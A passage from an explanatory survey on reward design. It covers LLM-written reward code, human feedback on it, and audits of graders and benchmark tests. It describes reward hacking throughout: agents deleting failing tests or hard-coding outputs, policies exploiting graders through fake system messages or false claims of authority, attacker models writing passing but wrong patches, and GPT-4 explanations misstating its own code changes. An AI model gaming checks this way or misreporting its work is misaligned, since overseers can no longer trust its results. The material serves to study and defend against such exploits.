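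The researchers tested human comments on a task that GPT-4 could not reliably solve in one attempt, stacking one cube on another and letting go. They took three first drafts of the reward code written from the task description alone and three written with a worked example from another task, and gave each draft two rounds of comments. For the drafts written with an example, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, and training became faster. The other drafts improved less.

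The difference may come from how GPT-4 organised the code. On simpler cube tasks, Xie and colleagues found that drafts based on an example separated the stages (approach, grasp, lift) with conditions, while drafts written without one added all the stage rewards together. A comment about letting go is easier to act on if the program has a separate stage for it. Xie and colleagues suggest having the model write the stages first and then fill in the reward terms interactively.

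Xie and colleagues did not compare their results with those from GPT-4 rewriting the program twice without comments, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. They also wrote the comments themselves, although the system is meant for general users. They looked only at the videos and learning curves, but they knew how rewards work and what usually goes wrong with them.

Their other test used an ambiguous instruction. They told a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to lie down, and it lay the wrong way up. The user commented that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and with a policy trained under the revised reward, the robot lay as the user wanted. The first program was arguably not at fault, since the instruction did not mention which way up the robot should be. The comment added a requirement that the user had not thought to state, and the cube program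 needs a similar addition if crushed cubes matter. In a separate count without any comments, Xie and colleagues judged that the Ant lay down successfully in 98 of 100 attempts.

Each round of comments requires another training run. Xie and colleagues suggest that evaluating what the code means before training starts could reduce the training needed, but they leave this to future work.

### Teaching a humanoid to run

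Ma and colleagues tried comments on a simulated humanoid whose task was to run as fast as possible. They changed the Eureka search in two ways: GPT-4 wrote one program per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the automatic summary of training. They kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would take no expertise. Ma and colleagues published all four comments and all five programs, so a reader can follow each complaint into the code:

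| Comment | What GPT-4 changed | Next problem |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves in squat jumps and should run | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping | A "duck walk" with a very low torso |
| The torso is too low | Doubled the upright reward, and added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height | Hopping on one foot |
| The robot hops and should run upright | Added penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation, and dropped the low-torso penalty and the height reward | The missing penalty |
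| The new program lost the low-torso penalty | Restored the penalty but not the height reward | None reported |

The first three comments describe what the robot did. The fourth is about the code, and anyone comparing the third and fourth programs could have made it before the fourth was used for training. That comment was incomplete, because the same revision had dropped the height reward, which was never restored. The final robot still ran well, so the missing reward may not have mattered.

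GPT-4 probably still had the earlier exchange in its prompt, because its reply to the fourth comment mentioned the "duck walk", which had come up two comments earlier. Including earlier turns does seem to help in general. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, showing the model the last four turns was one of only four design choices, out of 30, that clearly improved results. But even with those turns in the prompt, a revision can still lose what earlier comments achieved.

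The programs also contain a fault that none of the comments mentions. The jumping penalty is supposed to apply when both feet are off the ground. But according to the simulator code that Ma and colleagues gave to GPT-4, it uses the forces at two of the robot's joints instead of the force sensor readings, which come 21 places later in the list. The same line also adds up its result over all the robots training in parallel, so every robot gets the same penalty whatever it does. These errors may be why a robot with a penalty for jumping could still learn to hop. In response to the comment about hopping, GPT-4 added two new penalties but didn't fix the faulty line, which is still in the final program.

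GPT-4's explanations did not reliably describe its changes either. In the fourth round it proposed increasing the reward for an upright torso but left the multiplier at 2, so a person who read only the explanation would have approved a change that GPT-4 had not made.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the final robot trained with comments and one of the robot from the best automatic search. The students had not worked on the project and had varying experience with reinforcement learning. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran about 26% slower (5.58 against 7.53 on the benchmark's speed measure). If the students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

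The 20 votes are decent evidence that people preferred this robot's gait, but they all compare the same pair of policies, so they don't show how often comments would help. The automatic search also optimised only for speed, while the comments were about posture and gait. Still, producing the preferred gait with comments took only five programs, which is impressive given how many the automatic search tried.

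In a related experiment, Ma and colleagues started some searches from rewards that people had written. The results beat both the human rewards and the ordinary search on every task they selected. For example, on a task where two robot hands throw and catch an object, success rose from 33% to 64%. They hypothesize that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, a person's most valuable comment on the cube program would be that grip force matters, and the model could work out the formula.

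### Choosing between videos as well as commenting

Some preferences are hard to put into words. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) cites Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, and mostly asks people to choose instead of explain. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions per generation, and REvolve trains a policy with each. Ten evaluators then each watch 20 pairs of 30-to-40-second videos and pick the better video in each pair or declare a tie.

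An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, turns these choices into a score for each reward. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

and after the comparison A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two new policies, the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains about 24.

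Higher-rated rewards are more likely to become parents of the next generation. GPT-4 either changes one term of a single parent or combines the best terms of two. It also receives comments from evaluators, who tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were satisfactory or need work. A template turns the ticks into sentences. This is quick and consistent, but evaluators can't report a problem that has no box, such as crushed cubes if nobody had foreseen them.

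Hazra and colleagues compared the final policies using new evaluators. They tested both REvolve and Eureka with human feedback and with automatic feedback, which consisted of a hand-written score and training statistics.

| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door with a robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
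| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised Elo ratings in all six comparisons, by 46 to 123 points. With gaps of that size, evaluators should prefer the version with human feedback 57% to 67% of the time. The true rates could be higher, because ratings that all start at 1500 take many comparisons to spread out. On the driving task, a person driving in the simulator scored 1586, only slightly above REvolve.

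The experiment does not isolate the effect of the comments. The versions with human feedback differ from the automatic ones both in who chose the winning rewards and in what GPT-4 read about them, and the choices alone might explain the whole gain. Each search also had only two runs, because training takes so much computation. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, or roughly two weeks for all seven generations.

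*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods, and REvolve also did best there. But that version used the benchmark score in place of people, so the result isn't evidence that human feedback helps. The racing-game system for Gran Turismo, also in the benchmark's collection, uses less human feedback. In its original form, as the study describes it, a vision-language model compares the policies and a person comments only on the one it selects. The person has much less to watch, but never sees a good policy that the model rejected.

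### Commenting on a description of the reward

A person who can't read code might still be able to criticise a reward before training if it came with a description in words. Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, produces such a description as an intermediate step. As Ma and colleagues explain, one call to a language model fills in a template with sentences such as "object1 should be close to object2", and a second call turns the sentences into ready-made reward functions. The original system used model-predictive control, in which a planner works out actions as the robot moves, so changing the reward could change the behaviour without training a policy.

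Ma and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning as a baseline for Eureka, and one of its failures shows what a reader might catch. Two robot hands had to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The reward had six parts, each for bringing two things close together. One part paired the kettle's handle with the bucket's handle, and another paired the kettle's spout with the bucket's handle. Someone who has never programmed could object that pouring requires the spout to be over the bucket, and that there is no reason to bring the handles together. The policy succeeded 7% of the time. Those two parts may not have been the only cause, but questioning them would have taken little effort.

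The template that makes the reward easy to read also limits what it can express. When Xie and colleagues adapted the same method, it worked on only two of their ManiSkill tasks, partly because it could not describe an object with a complicated surface, such as an office chair, by a single point. A description can also hide a fault. "The cube should be close to the marker" sounds right but doesn't show that the robot gets the reward again at every step. A missing requirement might be easier to spot, since someone reading a short list of sentences could notice that none of them mentions grip force and ask about it.

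### One comment on the cube program

Suppose that someone sees the robot hovering, or works out from the code that it will, and writes "do not wait beside the marker". The comment is clear and correct, but a language model could act on it in several ways. The most literal is a penalty for being near the marker without finishing:

```python
waiting = -1.0 if d < 0.05 and not on_marker else 0.0
return closeness + success + waiting, done
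```

Another option is to subtract 0.5 at every step, which penalizes waiting anywhere. A third is to replace the closeness term with the potential-based version, which rewards changes in closeness. The table gives the return for four trajectories under each program. In the last trajectory, the arm grips the cube hard enough to carry it twice as fast, but crushes it.

| Trajectory | Original | Penalty within 5 cm | 0.5 off every step | Potential-based |
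|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact cube placed at step 51 | 17 | 14 | −9 | 10 |
| Cube held at 2 cm until step 200 | 74 | −79 | −26 | 0 |
| Cube held at 6 cm until step 200 | 59 | 59 | −41 | 0 |
| Crushed cube placed at step 26 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

With the penalty within 5 cm, the robot can still earn more by waiting at 6 cm, which scores 59, than by placing the cube, which scores 14. A reviewer who reran only the trajectory behind the complaint would miss this and approve the revision, because hovering at 2 cm now scores very low. The range calculation would reveal the problem, since the closeness term still gives almost 0.38 per step just outside the penalty zone, or about 57 over 150 steps.

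Subtracting 0.5 per step stops the hovering, since the closeness term never exceeds 0.5. But it also rewards speed, which exposes the other fault. Under the original program, an attempt that left the cube intact happened to score slightly higher than one that crushed it quickly, because a slower journey collects more closeness reward. After the revision, the attempt that crushes the cube scores 10 points higher. The revision could also cause trouble if the designer later made attempts end when the cube falls off the table. A robot that knocked it off after five steps would lose only about 2.5 points, while one that placed it carefully would lose 9.

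The potential-based version, if the model writes it correctly, removes the incentive to hover at any distance. It does not address the crushed cube, which the comment did not mention.

A more specific comment, such as "The robot should not keep earning reward while the cube stays still", would help the model choose by pointing it towards the third revision. Suggesting a remedy is riskier, because the model may simply carry it out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example in which a robot drops a cube as soon as it has lifted it, and the feedback recommends a larger reward for holding on. A similar suggestion for the cube program, a larger reward for finishing, would not stop the robot from waiting first.

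Every revision therefore needs the same checks as a new program, plus the tests that earlier comments suggested. For the cube program, this means trying the hovering script at several distances and keeping a trajectory with a crushed cube among those ranked, even when the latest comment is about something else. Listing the reward terms before and after each revision also helps. For the humanoid, such a list would have shown that two terms had disappeared, though the person commenting noticed only one.

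## Whether people can foresee faults by reading the code

Someone who reviews a new or revised program before training has no behaviour to watch and must predict it from the code. A reviewer who understands each line of the cube program can see that the closeness term gives up to 0.5 per step, but may not predict that a trained arm will therefore hover beside the marker. Someone who could not work out either from the code may still recognise hovering as a cheat when the arm does it. The available evidence suggests that people are much better at recognising exploits than at predicting them, although no experiment seems to have tested both on the same code.

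### Choosing between two rewards

The most direct evidence on whether people can foresee faults comes from a user study by Muslimani and colleagues. The study tested the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, their measure of how well a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Eleven practitioners with research experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for a four-by-four version of the grid world with food and water. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

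Each reward consisted of just four numbers, one for every combination of hunger and thirst, so understanding the code was easy. The participants also took a quiz on the rules, played the game themselves and watched clips of 12 trajectories, ranked from best to worst. Muslimani and colleagues counted a choice as correct if agents trained under the chosen reward did better than agents trained under the other one, averaged over three learning algorithms with 18 settings each. This was one of the pairs:

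| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Average steps without hunger after training | 31.6 | 1.2 |

The two rewards differ in one number. Under the second, an agent can earn 1.5 on most steps by staying at the water and drinking, and the trained agents hardly ever ate. This behavior is much like hovering beside the marker.

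When participants saw only the rewards and the ranked trajectories, they picked the better reward 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. Without the coefficient, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance. One of them found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Choices made without the coefficient also took about twice as long on average, though that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

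In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained under the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while agents trained under the better one averaged between about 30 and 52. If practitioners often miss differences this large when a reward consists of four numbers, they will probably miss some in reward code for a robot, which has more terms and is written for a more complicated environment.

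However, the task was in one way harder than finding a fault, because a reward can favour the right behaviour and still train agents badly. Four of the pairs included a reward function that gave 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for any state without hunger and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. In the layout that Muslimani and colleagues used for the ranked trajectories, the best possible agent eats on about 96 of the 200 steps, so it would collect at least 96 − 0.05 × 104 ≈ 91. An agent that stayed at the water could collect at most 0.2 × 200 = 40. A participant who did this sum correctly would have concluded that the reward favours eating and found nothing wrong with it. Yet the trained agents averaged only 1.6 steps without hunger, presumably because they found the water first and never learned anything better.

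The study can't show whether a few people predict much better than the rest. Three participants chose correctly every time without the coefficient, but each participant seems to have made only about four choices in each condition. If all 11 were equally able and right 65% of the time, each would have an 18% chance of getting all four right. About two perfect scores would then be likely, and about five participants would score no better than chance. The study is reasonable evidence about the average practitioner, at least in one tiny environment with rewards based on human-written ones.

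### Experts writing their own rewards

In an earlier study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people to write rewards for the same kind of grid. More than half were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. They had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents, watch them and revise their choices as often as time allowed. The ten whose agents performed best would get a bonus.

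Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the actual task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed in at least some layouts, even though they had been able to watch agents trained under it. The size of the grid may have been part of the problem. Only four of the first 12 participants succeeded on a six-by-six grid, compared with ten of the other 18 on a smaller one.

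Participants talked through their reasoning as they worked, and Booth and colleagues traced most of the faults to one habit. In 83% of the sessions, the participant rated how good each state was and turned the ratings into rewards. One reasoned that having neither need was best and having both was worst, and arrived at these numbers:

- hungry and thirsty: −1
- hungry, not thirsty: 0.3
- thirsty, not hungry: −0.35
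- neither: 1

This reward is defensible as a ranking of states, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often an agent visits each state. The same habit of ranking states could easily produce the closeness term in the cube program, since a cube near the marker is better placed than one far away.

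Knowing about the danger was not always enough to avoid it. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. Yet the same participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart. Someone who can describe an exploit in general terms may still need to work out the total rewards in a specific case.

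Participants also had trouble choosing among rewards they had already tried. Booth and colleagues studied 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in at least the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one under at least one algorithm. In one case, agents averaged about 28 steps without hunger per attempt with the earlier reward and 0.2 with the final one.

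Those participants may not have chosen badly, since the final reward may have suited the algorithm they were using. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents under 5,196 rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The rankings of the rewards under the two discount factors had a correlation of only 0.07. Under one reward, agents averaged roughly 6 steps without hunger per attempt with the higher discount factor and 47 with the lower. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on the ranking of 107 rewards that participants had written, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Chance differences between training runs probably lowered these figures somewhat, but a reviewer who doesn't know the training settings is unlikely to predict which of several rewards will do best. Spotting that an agent can benefit from staying at the water is a more modest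 goal, and much of that work is arithmetic.

Practitioners seem to rely on watching agents. In the survey that produced the 92% figure for trial and error, Booth and colleagues asked 24 people who had recently designed a reward how they had evaluated it. Eighteen had watched the agent after training and 12 had watched it during training, but only two had scored example trajectories, which can be done without any training. Seven said they had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

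### Rewards unlike those people write

Reward code from a language model might be harder to judge than these four numbers indicate, because it may not resemble anything the reviewer would have written. Ma and colleagues measured the correlation between Eureka's rewards and human-written rewards on nine simulated robot tasks. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and led to better policies. The correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few rewards correlated negatively with the human ones but performed much better. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka can find design principles that run counter to human intuition.

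They did not test whether people find such rewards harder to review, and the correlation is weak evidence that people would, because two rewards can be equally easy to read and still produce very different numbers. In one trajectory from the cube program, for example, the arm brings the cube to 2 cm from the marker and holds it there. The original closeness term is small while the cube is moving and stays at 0.45 once it stops. The potential-based version gives its rewards while the cube is moving and nothing while it is still. Without the final step, the correlation between the two is roughly −0.4, but the potential-based version isn't much harder to understand, and it lacks the original's hovering fault.

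Whatever the correlation, reviewers have to examine each term. One of the programs that Ma and colleagues published shows how easy it is to skip this. It trains a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation and has three clearly named terms: a reward for the right rotation, a reward for keeping the fingertips close to the object, and a penalty for angular velocity, meaning how fast the object spins. The penalty works like this:

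penalty = exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) if speed > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The penalty GPT-4 wrote falls from almost 1 just above a speed of 0.5 to 0.08 at a speed of 1 and less than 0.001 at a speed of 2. An object that spins fast therefore receives almost no penalty, which is presumably the opposite of the penalty's purpose. The penalty appears in a figure showing how Eureka improves its rewards, as an example of adding a new component.

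Reviewers will miss this mistake if they trust the term's name, but they can find it in a minute by checking whether the penalty rises with speed. Finding it doesn't tell them how the trained hand will behave. The total reward subtracts only 0.2 times the penalty, compared with a weight of 0.5 on the rotation reward, and spinning the object quickly may help the hand reach the target sooner. The mistake could be harmful, harmless or useful, and a reviewer would probably need a short training run to find out.

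### Recognising an exploit in a record

Recognising an exploit in a record of an agent's behaviour is easier than predicting one from the code, because the reviewer only has to decide whether the recorded behaviour does the task. To predict an exploit, the reviewer has to search through everything the agent might do for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested recognition of reward hacks with TRACE, a collection of 517 records of an AI agent working on programming tasks. The agent games its evaluation in 268 of them, for example by deleting a failing test or hard-coding the expected outputs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records and was told to make the cheating realistic and subtle. Three software engineers read them and judged whether each contained a reward hack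 and, if so, what kind.

They agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on whether a record contained a hack and 0.82 on the type of hack. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. They rated the records' difficulty at 2.5 out of 5 on average, where 2 meant a few minutes of review were enough and 3 meant about 15 minutes.

Deshpande and colleagues describe human performance on TRACE as strong, for subtle hacks as well as mechanical ones. This measure is partly circular, because human judgements also supply the correct answers. The engineers rejected about a fifth of the original records, especially those with subjective kinds of hack, so the rest are probably easier to agree on. The engineers also knew they were looking for reward hacking. TRACE supports the narrower conclusion that programmers who are told to look for cheating in a record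 can usually find it fairly quickly and agree on what they found.

Language models did worse. GPT-5.2, the best of those tested in January 2026, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one record at a time. F1 penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. The models often accepted a hack because the user in the record had accepted it, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. Newer models may well do better.

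GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it read the records in groups and could compare them. The models also did better when most of the records in a group were honest. Comparison probably helps people too, though Deshpande and colleagues did not test this. In the cube example, a closeness total of 74 looks suspicious mainly because an honest placement gets 6.7.

Recognition still depends on what the record contains, and the people who rated the care-robot videos often could not see the contact that mattered.

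### Reviewing test code

People have reviewed much more reward code for language models than for robots. A grader is reward code that judges a language model's output, often by running tests on a program the model wrote. Benchmarks use the same kind of tests, and the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had an unusually thorough human review before its release.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. A model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution has to pass tests that failed before the fix and tests that check whether everything else still works. In 2024, experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to filter out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Three of them independently examined each problem, and the final benchmark contains 500.

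The review missed a lot. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a later audit examined 138 of the 500 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or 82 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw that they reported. The flaws were as follows:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Example |
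|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix solved three issues, and the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a group. If none of the other 362 problems were flawed, 16% of the benchmark would be. The true figure is probably higher, but nobody audited the rest. Even 16% is a lot for problems that three experts had each examined for the same kind of flaw. The second group of reviewers had a useful clue about where to look, because a strong model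 kept failing the problems they were given.

Both main types of flaw cause false rejection, in which the tests fail a correct solution. False acceptance, in which a grader rewards an output that doesn't do the task, is the more worrying error for reward hacking. The audit was poorly suited to finding false acceptance. If a problem's tests were loose enough to pass incomplete solutions, o3 would probably have passed them consistently, and the problem would not have been in the sample. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about how many exploitable tests the 2024 reviewers let through.

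OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public problems, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged problem and judged 249 to be broken. A separate review of the same problems by AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

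The engineers and the agents disagreed most about loose tests, which check too little and so can let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems (about 69), and the agents' review did so in 4.1% (about 30). People therefore seem able to spot loose tests by reading them, but without an independent count of the truly loose tests, we can't tell whether the agents missed some or the engineers were too strict. Both figures also leave out any loose tests among the 445 problems that the filter did not flag, and neither measures the share of wrong solutions that the tests would accept.

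### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have planted known exploits in reward code written by a language model and measured how many of them people find before training. The closest evidence on prediction comes from the grid-world studies, in which people wrote rewards consisting of four numbers.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take working reward programs, insert a fault into half of them, and give reviewers the code, the task description, the time limit and the discount factor. The unaltered programs are necessary because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Each reviewer would first explain what every term does, then predict the behaviour an agent would learn, and finally watch a video of that behaviour and say whether it does the task. This would measure all three abilities on the same program. The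 researchers would also have to train agents with every program, to confirm that the planted faults can be exploited and to find any faults that were already there.

A moderate number of reviews would give a useful estimate. If reviewers found 70% of the faults in 50 independent reviews of faulty programs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 83%. The researchers should report results separately for exploitable terms, such as the one that led to hovering, and for missing requirements, such as that the cube stay intact.

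## Graders for language models: do faults found early predict what gets exploited?

Researchers have run an experiment on graders that is close to the missing one. They used software and language models, instead of people, to look for faults in a grader before training. They then trained a policy against the faulty grader and checked which faults the policy exploited.

A grader is reward code, like the cube program, though many graders return only 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Some graders run tests on a program, some compare a final answer with a reference, and some are language models prompted with a description of what to accept. The reward usually comes once, at the end of an attempt, so it can't add up during the attempt as it does for a hovering robot. A reviewer can check for false acceptance by writing a wrong answer and running the grader on it, which is much easier than scripting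 a robot.

People wrote the tests, rules or prompts behind most of the graders in these studies, so the studies are better evidence of which faults a policy exploits than of how often language models write faulty graders. The exception is a batch of tests that a language model wrote to repair weak graders, and most of those tests were wrong.

### Searching for wrong solutions that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched coding tasks for wrong solutions that pass their tests. The audit first appeared in June 2026, and later versions added results on training data. It began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests come from the projects' own developers. The search worked as follows:

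1. Claude Sonnet 4 received the description of the issue, the tests that a solution had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the real fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. It wrote up to three patches meant to pass without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's software ran the tests on the patches that Sonnet 4 was confident about.
3. A script compared each passing patch with the real fix and threw out copies.
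4. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as an exploit if its results differed from those of the real fix.

This found exploits for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the patches, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs. It fell to 32.0% when Sonnet 5.5 could not see part of the real fix. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

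Comparing patches with the real fix was essential. Sonnet 5.5 was told to cheat, but when it did not see the fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were still the real fix. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would have reported loopholes that did not exist.

An attacker may find exploits that an ordinary policy never would, so Rajan also checked solutions that had been used in training. The developers of the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B had fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories that had all passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that were not copies of the real fix, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the fix on a case that the issue describes.

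That figure is an upper bound on the share of wrong patches, since a patch can differ harmlessly, for example in the order of its output. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. That puts the share of wrong patches at 6.9%, and a second model's review gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. Two other training sets had lower rates, 5.4% and 2.3%. The model calls to check the first set cost about $46, or roughly five cents per trajectory, far less than the cost of training on bad data.

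### Repairing the tests

Sonnet 4 also wrote tests to close the loopholes. A good repair test should pass on the real fix and fail on the wrong patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the real fix, 65 (61.9%) failed on it, so a grader that included them would have rejected correct solutions. The mistakes Rajan examined were ordinary ones, such as importing from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of what the documentation says.

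Having a language model review the tests did not solve the problem. Over four runs of the repair process, the reviewer approved 92 tests as blocking an exploit. Running the tests could settle 61 of these approvals, and 30 of the 61 were wrong. In the cleanest comparison, the reviewer reported that seven of eight tasks had working repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A later version of the process kept only tests that passed on the real fix and failed on the wrong patch. It produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data. Model-written tests can therefore be useful if there is something reliable to check them against. New reward code for a robot has no real fix to test against, and the nearest substitute is trajectories that people have ranked.

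### Fuzzing graders

Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to graders for arithmetic answers, short Python programs and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Ray wrote a version of each grader with common bugs and a strict version without them, then ran both on the same altered answers. Answers that the buggy grader accepted and the strict one rejected were candidate exploits.

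Ray then added checks to the buggy graders one at a time. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each grader accepted.

| Output | Buggy grader | After adding checks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 83% | 23% with a clearly marked final answer required, 0% with a tighter numerical tolerance |
| Tool calls | 87% | 75% with the tool's name checked, 37% with the argument values checked, 0% after three more format checks |
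| Short programs | 55% | 26% with printed text ignored, 0% with hidden tests |

Ray planted the bugs and chose inputs that would trigger them, so the starting rates are not estimates for real graders. The reductions are more informative, since they show which checks lowered the rates most. For arithmetic, a check for contradictory answers gave no further reduction once the final answer had to be marked.

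Ray also tested existing open-source tools. The math checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer in the required form, so this is partly a disagreement about format. The tool jsonschema, which checks structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore include how many inputs the grader could read, because a perfect score may only reflect inputs it could not read.

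To see whether a learner would find the bugs, Ray used simple search methods in place of a language model. With only the reward as feedback, one search found an exploit in the arithmetic grader within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. If the search drew answers at random, about three quarters of the available answers must have been exploits, so this was an easy test. It shows that reward feedback can lead a search to a bug, but not that a language model would produce answers that exploit it.

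Ray recommends fuzzing a grader before training, adding checks for the exploits found, and then fuzzing it again with altered inputs that were not used to make the repairs. Designers should also confirm that correct answers still pass, because a stricter grader may reject valid answers in an unexpected format.

Altering correct outputs can reveal faults that an attacker misses. Rajan damaged the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows in each table and its minimum value. A separate AI attacker, given up to an hour per task, finished four of the five tasks with these faulty graders and failed to cheat on any of the four.

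### Why acceptance alone is a poor guide

An audit can find many faults that no policy ever exploits. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from the five best models available for checking, language model reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong. Both counts are lower bounds, but they suggest models trying to solve a task seldom produce the solutions an attacker would.

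Rajan also tested whether the faults explained scores on SWE-bench Verified. Across 134 submissions, the models' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to come from some tasks being easier to pass, because the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could get any patch to pass. Combining three attack runs showed a modest additional effect of weak tests.

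Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put the missing factor into a formula. A policy can learn to use a fault only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers the fault and the grader then accepts that answer. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the fault's exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of answers sampled at each step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the grader accepts the pattern. A designer can measure p and a before training.

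The graders in this study were language models that compared an answer with a reference, using prompts that people had written. The policy was a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learning to solve math problems. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer that such graders sometimes accept. In two of their tests, they made a pair of these patterns unusually common in the starting policy. With 256 answers per step, the figures were:

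| Test | Pattern | p | a | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Explanation with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Explanation with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

For the false claim of authority, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.33, so the policy initially receives about three undeserved rewards per step. In test A, someone who audited only the grader would expect the policy to exploit the empty explanation, because the grader accepts it more often. In test B, someone who looked only at the policy would expect it to exploit the fake system message. In both tests, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

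Exposure also gave a rough forecast of when this would happen. From their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues fitted the rule

step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

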